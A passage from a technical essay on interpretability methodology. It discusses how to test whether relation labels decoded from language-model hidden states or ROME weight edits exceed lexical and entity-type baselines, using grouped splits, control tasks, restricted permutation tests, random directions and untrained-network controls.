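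Choo and colleagues tested the role of wording directly. Their eight types combine three yes-or-no labels, which record whether a request needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or reasoning, and whether it changes something in the world. They had one language model write 220 requests with a misleading cue, and another check them. In one request, a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables, and the question is how many it lists. The title suggests looking up live data, but the answer is in the request. On these requests, scores fell from 83–86 per cent to 36–39 per cent for the text baselines, and from 92–95 per cent to 58–62 per cent for the hidden states. The hidden states evidently hold more than the misleading vocabulary, but it still lowers their scores considerably. Their larger advantage over the text baselines is partly by design, because the requests were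 written to defeat classifiers that rely on such cues.

Jeong and colleagues ran a similar test without writing new text. They selected passages with vocabulary typical of a different operation, and the hidden states of Qwen3-8B still gave an AUROC of 0.919, compared with 0.937 on all passages. This shows that the hidden states reflect how words combine, which a word count can't capture. It doesn't show that they contain information absent from the text, because GPT-5 assigned the labels from the text. Its labels matched the majority of human annotators on 64 of 84 passages.

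Refusals are different because the label describes the model's own behaviour. Kazei used the hidden state just before the model began its answer to predict whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer. Qwen's refusals nearly all began with "As of", and the model computes its first word from the last hidden state, so that state has to contain information about whether the model will refuse. The text of the question contains this information only indirectly. Llama's advantage was small, probably because the year mentioned in a question was enough to predict most refusals. Llama refused 97.5 per cent of the questions about recent events that it failed to answer correctly.

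Kazei notes that a model need not represent whether its answer will be correct, since that depends on the world as well as on the model. On Kazei's questions, Qwen's hidden states beat the strongest text baseline by 2.4 points, which is within the variation between folds. On PopQA, another set of factual questions, the lead was 4.4 points for Qwen and 24.9 for Llama. Kazei suspects that Llama's lead comes from a stage of its training that taught it to refuse questions it tends to get wrong. Whether hidden states add something beyond the text therefore doesn't depend only on the type of label.

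Hidden states do best in these studies when the label depends on how words combine or on what the model is about to do, and worst when particular words reveal the label. Relation labels in CounterFact are of the second kind if the baseline includes the template, which practically states the relation. Hidden states have better prospects if the baseline gets only the subject and object, because a model may have learned that Lancia makes cars even if the training facts don't mention it.

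### When a lexical baseline is too strict

A model that has processed the words "mother tongue" ought to represent the relation they name, and it may do so even if a decoder trained on its activations is less accurate than a word-count baseline. The full-prompt baseline is relevant to the claim that a layer has computed something the prompt doesn't state, but not to the weaker claim that the relation label can be decoded from that layer.

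Information taken from the words can also be interesting. Tayebi Arasteh asked the models to state the grade of evidence for each claim, and their median accuracy was 22 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Logistic regression on the same models' hidden states reached 47 per cent. The hidden states therefore contained information that was missing from the models' answers, even if all of it came from vocabulary.

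Some baselines use information that the model was never given. The most demanding of Kazei's four baselines includes a label for each question's category, such as well-known or obscure, which Kazei assigned when designing the questions. Hidden states that fail to beat this baseline may still contain information beyond the words of the question.

### Combining the words with the direction

Comparing two accuracies doesn't show whether one input adds information that the other lacks. Suppose a decoder that uses the words labels 70 of 100 facts correctly, and one that uses the direction labels 60 correctly, including 20 of the 30 that the first gets wrong. The decoding advantage is −10 points, but a decoder that used the correct label whenever either input gave it would be right on 90 facts.

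A combined-input test measures this added value. It is best to combine the predictions of the two decoders, because a single classifier on thousands of joined coordinates would overfit a small fact set. Each relation k gets the score

s(k) = α log p_words(k) + β log p_direction(k),

and the prediction is the relation with the highest score. With β = 0 this reduces to the lexical baseline. Suppose that the words give "manufacturer" a probability of 0.6 and "country of origin" 0.4, while the direction gives them 0.3 and 0.7. With α = β = 1, the scores rank the relations by the products 0.18 and 0.28, so the combined prediction is "country of origin".

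1. Divide the training facts into folds. Get each fact's probabilities from a lexical decoder and a direction decoder that trained on the other folds.
2. Use these probabilities to fit α and β, and fit α a second time with β fixed at zero.
3. Retrain both decoders on all the training facts and apply them to the test facts.
4. Compare the accuracy with and without the direction on the same test facts.

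The first step matters because a decoder is overconfident about facts it trained on. If the researcher fitted α and β to such probabilities, the input whose decoder overfits more would get too much weight. A nearest-centroid decoder doesn't produce probabilities, but its negated squared distances can replace the logarithms.

Tayebi Arasteh ran a different combined test, adding a single lexical score to the hidden-state features and training one classifier on everything. This classifier did not beat TF-IDF alone in any of the 22 models, and it scored 5.6 points lower on average. An ideal combination should lose little or nothing, since its inputs included the lexical score. The combined AUROC was about 73, less than two points above the hidden states alone, so the classifier evidently made little use of that score. The score was a single number in place of four probabilities, added to a very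 large number of other features. The test is therefore weaker evidence against the hidden states than it seems.

In another of Tayebi Arasteh's tests, the grade decoded from the hidden states still had a rank correlation of 0.114 with the true grade when the lexical score was held constant, which suggests that the hidden states make a small contribution. The paper reports that this correlation was not significant in any of the models. That is puzzling, because with 3,093 claims a correlation of that size would normally be about six standard errors from zero.

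The gain from combining inputs depends on which lexical decoder the test uses. If the decoder gets only the subject and object, the direction can improve on it just by carrying some information about the template. If the decoder gets the full prompt and each relation has only one template, it can identify every relation from the template, so there are no errors for the direction to correct. The test is most useful when the wording of the test facts is new to both decoders.

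## Relations that can be guessed from entity types, repeated objects or templates

A decoder that recognises a person and a country can answer "citizenship" without detecting anything about citizenship, as long as no other relation on its list links people to countries. With only eight relations, such guesses are often right. *counterfact tracing*, the copy of CounterFact that Vicidomini used, has facts like these for the eight:

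| Relation label | Subject | True object | Types |
|---|---|---|---|
| mother tongue | Danielle Darrieux | French | person, language |
| languages spoken | Gilad Atzmon | Hebrew | person, language |
| official language | Northwest Territories | English | place, language |
| citizenship | Mahmoud Fawzi | Egypt | person, country |
| country of origin | Shree Pundalik | India | film, country |
| continent | Pidgeon Island | Antarctica | place, continent |
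| manufacturer | Ferrari F40 | Ferrari | product, company |
| sport position | Percy Snow | linebacker | person, position |

A decoder that recognises only the object's type gets the last three relations right, and guesses among three relations for a language and two for a country:

(3 × 1 + 3 × 1/3 + 2 × 1/2) / 8 = 5/8 = 62.5%.

If K equally common relations fall into G groups and the decoder can distinguish only the groups, its accuracy is G/K. The subject's type alone separates the eight relations into four groups (people, places, products, and films or similar works), which gives an accuracy of 50 per cent. The subject's and object's types together separate all the relations except mother tongue and languages spoken, which gives 7/8, or 87.5 per cent. That is higher than both published accuracies, 74.17 per cent for Qwen and 81.67 per cent for Llama.

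The calculation assumes perfect type recognition, which is unlikely with sixty pairs per relation, and it doesn't show that Vicidomini's decoder used types at all. The published accuracies do show that the decoders used something beyond the object's type, which could be the subject's type, particular words or the template. Even if Qwen's decoder made no mistakes on continents, manufacturers and sport positions, it must have labelled at least 59 per cent of the other facts correctly, and Llama's at least 71 per cent, whereas guessing within object types would give 40 per cent. The decoders need not have distinguished mother tongue from languages spoken, since Qwen's could have mislabelled every fact in those two relations and still have scored 75 per cent.

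Vicidomini's other measurements suggest that types do matter inside these models. Vicidomini fitted a separate truth axis for each relation, and the axes for the three language relations resembled one another, with cosines from 0.27 to 0.76 in Qwen and from 0.55 to 0.69 in Llama. The axis for sport position was nearly at right angles to all the others. But the axis for country of origin also resembled the language axes, especially in Llama, so the object's type can't fully explain the similarities. These measurements also describe truth axes, whereas the decoder used write directions.

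### Memorised words

A classifier can also learn that one particular word goes with one label. Levy and colleagues described this in 2015 for classifiers that decide whether one word is a more general term for another, and named it lexical memorisation. *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* (2016) gives the example of a classifier trained on (dog, animal), (cat, animal) and (cow, animal), which may learn that "animal" is usually a correct general term and accept any new pair that ends in it. For example, models trained on *HyperLex* (2016), a collection of word pairs rated for how far one is a type of the other, gave a high score to (plant, animal).

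Levy and colleagues found that scores fell when training and test pairs had no words in common, and recommended splitting the data that way. In the BERT experiment that Cao and colleagues describe, the fall was from above 90 per cent to below 60.

Giving the training and test sets separate vocabularies stops a classifier from memorising words but not from recognising types. *Hypernyms under Siege* (2016) points out that "device" and "appliance" have similar vectors, so a classifier can apply what it learned about one in training to the other in the test. The paper then added false pairs made by swapping the general terms of true pairs, which could produce a pair like (apple, animal). The best supervised method's average precision, which is 1 when all true pairs rank first, fell from 0.995 to 0.575.

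A decoder could guess some relation labels from repeated objects or from names in the subject. In the preview of *counterfact tracing*, French is the true object in five of the nine mother-tongue facts, and Antarctica is the true object in five of the six continent facts. A decoder could therefore do well on continents by recognising Antarctica. Seven of the eight manufacturer facts have the maker's name in the subject, as in "Ferrari F40" and "Nissan Laurel".

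Repeated objects also matter when the decoder has to output the object itself. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026), Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues studied linear maps from a model's vector for a subject to the object of a relation, and measured how often each map gave the same answer as the model. They tried to predict this rate for 28 relations using a readout that never received the relation. They fitted the readout on other subjects of the same type, with the prompt "{} is known for". The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the measured rates, which suggests that much of what makes a relation decodable is in the subject's vector before the prompt names the relation.

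The predictions were too low for some relations with few possible answers, such as a landmark's continent, where 189 subjects share each answer on average. They were too high for a person's father, where nearly every subject has a different answer. A map can therefore look good because there are few possible answers, even if the answer is not prominent in the subject's vector.

### What edits have in common

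ROME's update to a weight matrix depends on the subject, the inserted object and the prompt, so Youssef and colleagues expected updates that share any of these to be similar. They list one example for each of their 31 CounterFact relations. In these examples, nine relations have cities as objects, five have languages, five have companies, three have countries, and the other nine each have their own object type. With these thirteen types, a classifier that always recognised the object's type and guessed among the relations sharing it would have an accuracy of 13/31, or 42 per cent. Recognising the subject's type as well would raise this to roughly 75 per cent, depending on how finely the subjects are divided into types.

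With thirty relations, the decoder scored 65 per cent for GPT-2 XL and 57 per cent for GPT-J. Both scores are higher than the object's type alone could explain, but lower than the subject's and object's types together could. Llama's score of 27 per cent is lower than the object's type alone could produce. The inserted object can certainly be recovered, since the models that Youssef and colleagues retrained to output it were still right for 87 to 99.7 per cent of ROME edits, depending on the model, when the edits came from eleven relations absent from the training set.

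Youssef and colleagues repeated the relation decoding on facts from Yago, another knowledge base. With fifteen relations, accuracy was much higher than on CounterFact:

| Facts | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 76.19% | 72.77% | 44.05% |
| Yago | 92.32% | 83.87% | 74.27% |

The Yago relations include the river that another river flows into, the code of an airport and the parent taxon of a species, and these entity types are easy to tell apart. Prompt wording may matter as much, because the Yago examples appear to use one prompt per relation ("The band of Jeff Tweedy is", "The band of Iain Matthews is"), while CounterFact has several. If every edit in a relation used the same prompt, the decoder could learn to recognize the trace that prompt leaves in the weights.

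Weight edits allow a better controlled test than activations because the inserted fact doesn't have to be true. A researcher could choose a city for each person in a set, then edit that person's place of birth, place of death and place of work to that city. The three relations would then have identical subjects and objects, so a decoder could label them only from what the prompt contributed.

### Splits that separate objects, subjects or templates

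For existing facts, the usual remedy is a grouped split, which keeps all facts that share an object on the same side of the division between training and test. Minimal pairs complicate this because each has two objects. One pair contrasts French with English, another contrasts Dutch with English, and a third contrasts Greek with Dutch, so they all have to stay together. In the preview, such links join all nine mother-tongue facts into one group. The researcher can get round this by assigning objects to sides before forming the pairs:

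1. List the objects of all relations together, so that French is a single entry whether it is a mother tongue or an official language.
2. Assign each object to the training side or the test side, and check that every relation has objects on both.
3. Put each fact on the side of its true object. If the false object is on the other side, replace it with one of the same type from the correct side.
4. Choose the layer and any other settings with folds grouped in the same way within the training facts.
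5. Report the accuracy beside the accuracy from an ordinary split.

Step 3 avoids discarding facts. If the researcher split the objects in half at random and kept the original false objects, about half the pairs would have one object on each side and would have to be dropped. Step 4 follows *Improving Hypernymy Detection*, where tuning favoured memorisation when the validation set shared words with the training set.

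Lower accuracy on the grouped split suggests memorisation but doesn't prove it, since the decoder also trains on a narrower range of objects. When the objects are continents, there are only seven to divide, and the side of the split with Antarctica may get most of the facts. Balanced accuracy prevents these unequal sizes from distorting the result.

Vicidomini split the data into folds by pair. The paper states that training and test pairs in its truth tests have disjoint objects, but it describes no grouping by object. With sixty continent pairs and seven continents, folds split only by pair would almost certainly share objects.

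Grouping by subject should put names that share words in the same group. A decoder that has learned about "Ferrari F40" can easily label "Ferrari Mondial", even though they are different subjects.

Splitting by template requires at least two templates per relation. Vicidomini writes that each CounterFact relation contributes one template, but the data set has at least five for mother tongue, including "The native language of {} is" and "{}, speaker of". Either the study kept one wording per relation or its description is wrong. In both cases, CounterFact already has the wordings needed to train on one set and test on another. Some relations also share a template. For example, "Percy Snow, the" is a prompt for a sport position and "Toko Yasuda, the" is one for an instrument. In the preview, though, none of the eight relations shares a template with another, so the wording still identifies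 the label.

### Relations that share types

Grouped splits don't stop a decoder from recognising entity types, so it helps to choose relations that share the same subject and object types. Three CounterFact relations link people to cities: place of birth, place of death and place of work. A decoder that recognised only types would score one third on them. Youssef and colleagues already have 100 edits for each of these relations, so they could run this comparison without making new edits. For three relations drawn at random, their decoder scored 97 per cent for both GPT models and 85 per cent for Llama. Similar scores on the three person–city relations would be much stronger evidence that the edited weights carry more than type information.

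Each of the three relations also has several templates. One could train a decoder on "was born in", "died in the city of" and "worked in the city of", and test it on "is native to", "passed away at" and "found employment in". Success would mean that the decoder uses something common to different wordings of the same relation.

*Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces* (2026), by Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara, holds types fixed in another way. For each relation, they paired every first word with every second word and treated all but the true pairs as unrelated, so related and unrelated pairs contain the same words. This tests whether two words stand in a given relation, not which relation a fact belongs to. CounterFact's false objects serve the same purpose, so they control for entity type much better in truth detection than in relation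 decoding.

If the relations are already fixed, a confusion matrix shows which ones the decoder mixes up. Suppose each language relation has 30 test facts. In this table, each cell gives how many the decoder labels mother tongue, languages spoken and official language, in that order:

| True label | Recognises the object's type | Recognises both types |
|---|---|---|
| mother tongue | 10, 10, 10 | 15, 15, 0 |
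| languages spoken | 10, 10, 10 | 15, 15, 0 |
| official language | 10, 10, 10 | 0, 0, 30 |

Neither decoder has any information about the relations beyond their types, yet the second labels 67 per cent of these facts correctly, twice the accuracy of guessing among the three. Averaging over the language relations would hide that it can't distinguish the first two. For each pair of relations that share both types, the researcher should therefore compare the accuracy within that pair with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

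### Shuffling labels only within a type

The usual permutation test shuffles relation labels across all facts, so a decoder that recognises entity types will pass it. A restricted version shuffles labels only among facts of the same type. Its null hypothesis is that the labels are unrelated to the directions among facts of the same type.

Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, used restricted shuffling to control for how words look. They gave image models pictures of written words and computed a direction for each word. One question was whether a noun's direction revealed its category, such as animal, food or plant. If plant names tended to be longer than animal names, the directions could reveal the category through word length alone, without encoding meaning.

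Gjølbye and colleagues took 384 nouns, 64 from each of six categories, and divided them into four clusters of similar spelling, each with 16 nouns from every category. They trained a nearest-centroid decoder, the kind Vicidomini used, on half the nouns and tested it on the other half. For DINOv3-7B, a model trained only on images, the decoder's accuracy was 39.6 per cent, compared with 16.7 per cent by chance. They then divided the words into three bands by length and shuffled the category labels only among words in the same band and cluster. None of 2,000 shuffles reached that accuracy, so p = 1/2,001. In a separate test of whether two models agree on which words are related, they shuffled only among words of the same length.

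Restricted shuffling controls only for the properties that define the groups. On another measure, the share of a noun's ten nearest neighbours that belong to its own category, even an untrained network got p = 0.039. This could be chance, but suffixes and other visual features may also differ between categories within a length band. Gjølbye and colleagues therefore also compared the trained models with the untrained network.

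For Vicidomini's relations, the procedure would be:

1. Group the facts by object type, or by the types of both subject and object.
2. Shuffle the labels within each group. The labels for continent, manufacturer and sport position stay where they are, because each of these relations is alone in its group.
3. Retrain and test the decoder after every shuffle, and compute the p-value as usual.

A decoder that recognised object types perfectly would now average about 62.5 per cent in the shuffled runs instead of 12.5, and its accuracy with the true labels would have to be higher than that. If facts were grouped by both subject and object type, only the labels for mother tongue and languages spoken would be swapped, and the shuffled runs could average as much as 87.5 per cent. These averages would be lower for a decoder that recognised types poorly. The researcher therefore doesn't have to assume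 how well the decoder recognises types, but does have to assign each fact to the right group.

Restriction can leave too few labellings for a small p-value. With two facts for each of the eight relations, and with groupings that differ only in the names of the relations counted once, the limits are:

| Shuffling | Distinct groupings | Lowest p |
|---|---|---|
| Across all facts | 2,027,025 | 0.0000005 |
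| Within object types | 45 | 0.022 |
| Within subject and object types | 3 | 0.33 |

In the last row, the test cannot give a significant result. A p-value below 0.05 would require at least four facts per relation, and detecting a modest effect would require far more. Vicidomini's sixty facts per relation allow more than 10³⁴ groupings even in this case, so the number of labellings would not limit the test.

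Even in a large fact set, finer groups can leave too few labels to shuffle. If the researcher shuffles only among facts with the same object, any object that occurs in a single relation contributes nothing to the test. Wide bands, such as the three length bands for nouns, leave more labels free to move but control less tightly. If each template belongs to one relation, shuffling within templates changes no labels and the p-value is always 1. To control for wording, the researcher then needs a second template for each relation and a split that separates the two templates.

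## Control tasks, random directions and untrained networks

A grouped split keeps a memorised object from helping the decoder. A control task leaves the split alone and measures how easily the decoder can memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced the idea for decoders that predict each word's part of speech. They drew a random part of speech for every distinct word and used it wherever the word occurred. If "walk" becomes a preposition in every sentence, information about grammar is no help, and the decoder has to recognise the word and remember its label. The selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

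selectivity = accuracy with the real labels − accuracy with the control labels.

Hewitt and Liang tried this on the first layer of ELMo, an older language model:

| Decoder | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |

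The three decoders are about equally accurate on the real labels, but the large network can also learn arbitrary labels for most words. Its accuracy is therefore weaker evidence that ELMo represents grammar.

### A control task for relation labels

In relation decoding, objects can take the place of words, because they recur across facts. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds its control task in two steps, which carry over directly. The researcher first draws one random relation label for each object, then relabels every training and test fact according to its object. The decoder has to be trained and tuned again on the new labels. Here is how the result differs from shuffling:

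| Subject and object | Real label | Control label | Shuffled label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danielle Darrieux, French | mother tongue | continent | manufacturer |
| Léon Blum, French | mother tongue | continent | continent |
| Ferrari F40, Ferrari | manufacturer | mother tongue | mother tongue |
| Ferrari Mondial, Ferrari | manufacturer | mother tongue | continent |
| Pidgeon Island, Antarctica | continent | mother tongue | manufacturer |
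| Mount Erebus, Antarctica | continent | mother tongue | mother tongue |

A decoder that recognises the objects can learn the control labels from the first fact of each pair and apply them to the second. It can't do this with the shuffled labels, which have no pattern to learn.

Control accuracy has a ceiling. If a share r of the test facts have objects that also occur in training, even perfect memorisation gives an expected accuracy of only

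r + (1 − r)/K.

With eight relations and r = 80 per cent, that is 82.5 per cent. With a split grouped by object, r is zero and any decoder has a control accuracy of 12.5 per cent, so a control task needs an ordinary split.

Subjects and templates are poor substitutes for objects when assigning random labels. Subjects rarely recur, so giving each one a random label is almost the same as shuffling the labels. If each relation has a single template, giving it a random label only renames the relation, and the decoder does as well as before.

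High selectivity doesn't rule out guessing from entity types. A decoder that recognised only the object's type would score 62.5 per cent on Vicidomini's eight relations. It would do much worse on the control labels, because objects of the same type, such as French and Hebrew, would usually have different labels. Its selectivity could approach 50 points even though it had detected nothing about the relations beyond the types of their objects.

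Hewitt and Liang report selectivity as a difference without a p-value. A researcher can turn it into a test by drawing many sets of control labels and counting how often accuracy on them reaches accuracy on the real labels. The null hypothesis is that relations attach to objects arbitrarily. Rejecting it shows that the objects of a relation share something that the decoder uses, possibly their type.

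Hewitt and Liang also write that only the decoder can learn a control task, because the labels are random. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes this. Its method, which prompts the language model for the label, scored 74.5 per cent on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.8 points below its score on the real ones. The objection seems right, because a vector that identifies a word also determines any label that depends only on the word. In Hewitt and Liang's own results, a linear decoder scored 71.2 per cent on the control labels with ELMo's first layer but 65.2 per cent with its second, so control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the decoder.

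### Shuffled labels under the name of selectivity

Jackson, Li and Edelstein (2026), in *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states*, had Gemma 3 4B write 270 introductions to research articles, one for each combination of 45 prompt templates and six personas, three British and three Chinese. Logistic regression on the hidden states at layer 18 predicted the persona's nationality with 96.8 per cent accuracy, compared with an average of 49.9 per cent over 100 runs with shuffled labels. They report the difference, 0.469, as selectivity, and cite Hewitt and Liang.

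Shuffling the labels text by text removes every pattern that a decoder could memorise, so with two balanced classes its average accuracy is close to 50 per cent even if it can memorise a great deal. Selectivity measured against these shuffled labels is therefore accuracy minus chance.

A control task in the original sense could group the personas in ways other than by nationality. Each persona has its own clause in the prompt, and the model attends to the prompt while it writes, so a decoder might recognise the six clauses and memorise which are British. There are ten ways to divide six personas into two groups of three, and nationality is one of them. If the other nine were just as easy to decode, the result would be evidence that the decoder recognises prompts, not that the model has a general representation of nationality. The paper gives some reason to suspect this, since the same kind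 of decoder identified the persona's role, student or postdoc, with 94.0 per cent accuracy.

Shuffling single texts also does not account for the topic shared by the six texts from each template. A word-count classifier in the same study scored only 37.1 per cent on nationality, far below 50, probably because it relied on topic. When one British text is held out, three of the other five texts on its topic are Chinese, so a classifier that relies on topic tends to be wrong. The shuffled average of 49.9 per cent is not the right comparison for such a classifier.

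*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) randomly permutes the target values and also calls this a control task. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes control tasks as tasks that assign random labels to inputs, but omits the rule that each word keeps its label.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two controls to test a decoder that predicts whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning helps the model recover the correct answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a decoder could do well just by detecting position. The first control gives all states at a position the same random label, and selectivity against it measures what the decoder finds beyond position. The second shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which tests whether the decoder can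 separate successes from failures at that position. All 50 probes at the main layers did better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in a Llama model and 0.26 in a Qwen model.

### Random directions

Random directions can replace the decoder's input vectors or the axes onto which it projects them. *Probing with Noise* (2022) trains its probe on randomly generated input vectors, so the probe can learn only how common each class is. Random vectors with the same lengths as the real ones would also preserve any difference in length between relations. Nearest centroids and logistic regression can make little use of length alone, so with K balanced relations, both should score about 1/K. This control therefore adds little to shuffling the labels.

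The second kind keeps the real states but projects them onto random axes. It suits claims about particular axes, such as the 50 principal components that Youssef and colleagues use. A random projection onto m axes, after rescaling, typically changes squared distances by a fraction of about √(2/m), or 20 per cent for 50 axes, so nearest-centroid predictions may change little. If 50 random axes gave the same accuracy as the 50 principal components, the components would have no special connection with the relation label.

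Random axes can do surprisingly well. Contrast-consistent search, or CCS, looks for a direction that separates true from false answers without using labels. It processes each question with the answer "yes" and again with "no", and trains a linear probe to give the two versions probabilities p₀ and p₁ that minimise

(p₀ + p₁ − 1)² + min(p₀, p₁)².

The loss in contrast-consistent search (CCS) has two terms. The first is small when the probabilities that the probe assigns to a statement and its negation add up to 1, and the second is small when one of them is close to 0. On some easy data sets, untrained probes with random weights average 75 per cent accuracy, while trained CCS probes reach about 95 per cent. Comparing the trained probes with a 50 per cent baseline would attribute about 45 points to training, although untrained probes already achieve 25 of them.

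Part of the explanation is how researchers score CCS. The method doesn't determine which end of its direction means "true", so researchers swap all predictions if accuracy is below 50 per cent. With n test questions and no signal, this raises the expected accuracy to about 50 + 40/√n per cent, which is 54 per cent for 100 questions.

The rest comes from the states themselves. Suppose that the difference between the "yes" and "no" versions of a question is μ plus noise when "yes" is correct, and −μ plus noise when "no" is. Let s be the length of μ divided by the total spread of the noise. If the noise is normally distributed over many dimensions, a random probe has an average accuracy, after swapping, of

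1/2 + arctan(s)/π.

With s = 1 this is exactly 75 per cent. A random direction is nearly at right angles to μ, but it picks up equally little of the noise, so it can still separate true from false if μ is long enough. This helps explain why researchers found 20 CCS probes at right angles to one another with only slightly decreasing accuracy. Many directions separate two well-separated clusters, so the 20 probes need not represent 20 different kinds of information.

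A researcher who clusters directions without labels and then matches eight clusters to eight relations can choose among 40,320 matchings. Matching random clusters in the same way would show how much accuracy this choice adds. A relation decoder trained on named labels involves no such choice, because the labels already fix which output stands for which relation.

### Choosing from many random features

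Sparse autoencoders give the researcher even more to choose from. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Its encoder determines which features are active, and its decoder (unrelated to a relation decoder) gives each feature a direction. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained versions with the encoder vectors or the decoder directions fixed at random values, or with the decoder directions kept close to random starting values.

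In sparse probing, the researcher picks the one feature whose average activation best separates two classes, such as two topics, and trains a linear probe on it. Partly random autoencoders scored 0.69 on this test and fully trained ones scored 0.72, compared with 0.50 for guessing. The results varied with the settings. In one case, an autoencoder with random decoder directions scored 0.70, the same as the trained one, while one with random encoder vectors scored 0.65.

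Korznikov and colleagues attribute much of this to the size of the dictionary, since some of its tens of thousands of features will match a class by luck. The dictionary for Gemma 2 2B had 73,728 features in 2,304 dimensions. Among that many random directions, the closest to any given target has a cosine of about 0.09 with it, more than four times the typical size of 0.02. Training also explains part of the result, because the parts that weren't fixed still learned from 500 million tokens of text. Because luck plays a part, a researcher who reports the best of many features should compare it with the best of equally many random ones. Korznikov and colleagues drew some of their random directions from the covariance of the activations, which is a stricter control because these directions lie where activations vary most.

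### Untrained networks

The broadest control repeats the whole analysis on a network with the same architecture but random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a linear probe appears to decode the sentiment of film reviews from a BERT language model with random weights. The title refers to a study in which standard brain-scan statistics appeared to show a dead salmon responding to photographs of people.

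An appendix, which they updated in November 2026, turns the control into a test. They randomise the weights B times, train a new probe on each random network, and count the b networks that score at least as well as the trained one. The p-value is (1 + b)/(B + 1), as for shuffled labels, but the labels stay in place and the networks vary. With B = 100, Méloux and colleagues found:

| Label | Model | Against guessing or a simple baseline | Against random networks |
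|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 1,000 sentences | BERT | All layers better | No layer significantly better |
| Part of speech, 500 sentences | BERT | Layers across the network better | Only middle layers better |
| Coordinates of places | Pythia-160M | Better from the embeddings onwards | Better by the final layers |

At the 5 per cent level, the first row means that at least five of the 100 random networks matched trained BERT at every layer. For places, the control used random layers but kept the trained embeddings. The embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variance in latitude and longitude, and a probe could still explain 38 per cent after all the random layers.

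The p-value relies on the assumption that, under the null hypothesis, the trained network is one more draw from the random ones. This is at best an approximation, and the choice of random network matters because a trained network may differ from random ones in ways unrelated to the label, such as the scale of its weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared sparse autoencoders on several versions of the Pythia models. Networks with new random weights, matched to the mean and variance of each trained matrix, resembled the trained model more closely than the same model did before training, so matching the scale gives the stricter test.

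Méloux and colleagues also suggest random rotations as a control. For relation decoding, applying the same rotation to every direction is useless because it doesn't change nearest-centroid predictions.

### Do untrained networks only measure words?

One objection is that random layers preserve the words of the input, so beating them only means beating another lexical baseline. The evidence supports the premise that they preserve the words. When Heap and colleagues replaced the embeddings with new noise at each occurrence of a token, so that repeated words no longer shared a vector, their interpretability scores fell to near chance. In their random networks, autoencoder features also stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth, while in trained networks they became less specific in later layers. Hewitt and Liang found that a linear decoder labelled parts of speech almost as well from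 an untrained network (96.3 per cent) as from ELMo's second layer (96.6 per cent). But on the control labels the decoder scored 75.7 per cent with the untrained network and 65.2 per cent with ELMo, so words were easier to recognise in the untrained network.

Méloux and colleagues accept that part-of-speech information is already in the embeddings and survives random layers. They reply that the control should measure exactly this, because the aim is to find how much the trained model adds. A layer that fails the test may therefore still contain the label.

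An untrained network also has an advantage over the embedding layer as a lexical baseline. At a full stop, the embedding layer contains nothing about the rest of the sentence, but in an untrained network random attention still brings in earlier words and the feed-forward layers combine them nonlinearly. Vicidomini could compute write directions in untrained copies of Qwen and Llama, choosing the layer in each copy by the same procedure. This baseline would share the token, the subtraction and the architecture with the original analysis, and avoid the cancellation that weakens the published baseline. Whether to keep the trained embeddings depends on the claim. They already place "Lancia" near "Ferrari", so keeping them isolates what the layers add, while randomising them also counts what the embeddings have learned.

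### A proposal for edited weights

The equivalent control for edited weights would be to edit untrained networks. This is a proposal; Youssef and colleagues compare their relation decoder only with random guessing. A researcher would randomise the layers of GPT-2 XL, keep its embeddings, and run ROME with the same subjects, prompts and false objects. The key k would still depend on the subject's words, and the target vector t on the object and the prompt. A decoder trained on these edits would show how well the words predict the relation without trained layers. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least 20 random networks, so ten relations with 100 edits each would take 20,000 edits. ROME may fail more often on random networks, so the comparison should include only facts for which the edit works in both the trained and random networks.

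A control that takes less compute reuses the existing edits to find out what the subject contributes. It replaces u in every update uvᵀ with the same random vector. Flattened into vectors, two updates u₁v₁ᵀ and u₂v₂ᵀ have the dot product (u₁ · u₂)(v₁ · v₂), so after the replacement the products are proportional to v₁ · v₂. The decoder can then use only v, which depends on the subject alone. Using a different random vector for each update would make nearly all the products close to zero, so the decoder would lose access to v as well.

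| Control | Null hypothesis | What rejection supports |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Labels and directions are independent | The directions carry some information about the label |
| Control task by object | Relations attach to objects arbitrarily | The decoder uses something that a relation's objects share, perhaps their type |
| Random vectors of matched length | The directions carry no more about the label than their lengths do | Orientation matters |
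| Random axes | The chosen axes are no better than random ones | The label is easier to read along the chosen axes |
| Untrained networks | The trained network is one more random draw | The trained weights make the label easier to decode |
| Edits of untrained networks (proposal) | Edits of the trained network are like edits of random ones | What the model learned in training makes the relation easier to read from the edit |

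### Decodable information and what the model uses

None of these controls can show that the model uses the relation label. A decoder can exploit patterns in a vector that the model's later layers do not respond to. For example, a probe can decode the sentiment of a review from a BERT model with random weights, which has not learned to use sentiment. Jackson and colleagues make the same reservation about nationality. Their probe identified it almost perfectly, although they found no significant differences in grammar or hedging between the British and Chinese texts as a whole. To test whether the model uses the label, a researcher has to change the direction inside the model and check whether the answers change as expected. Such interventions also need random controls. When Korznikov and colleagues edited single attributes, for example moving Paris to Japan while keeping its language French,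 partly random autoencoders scored 0.73 and fully trained ones 0.72.

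## Bootstrap intervals and paired tests for a decoding advantage

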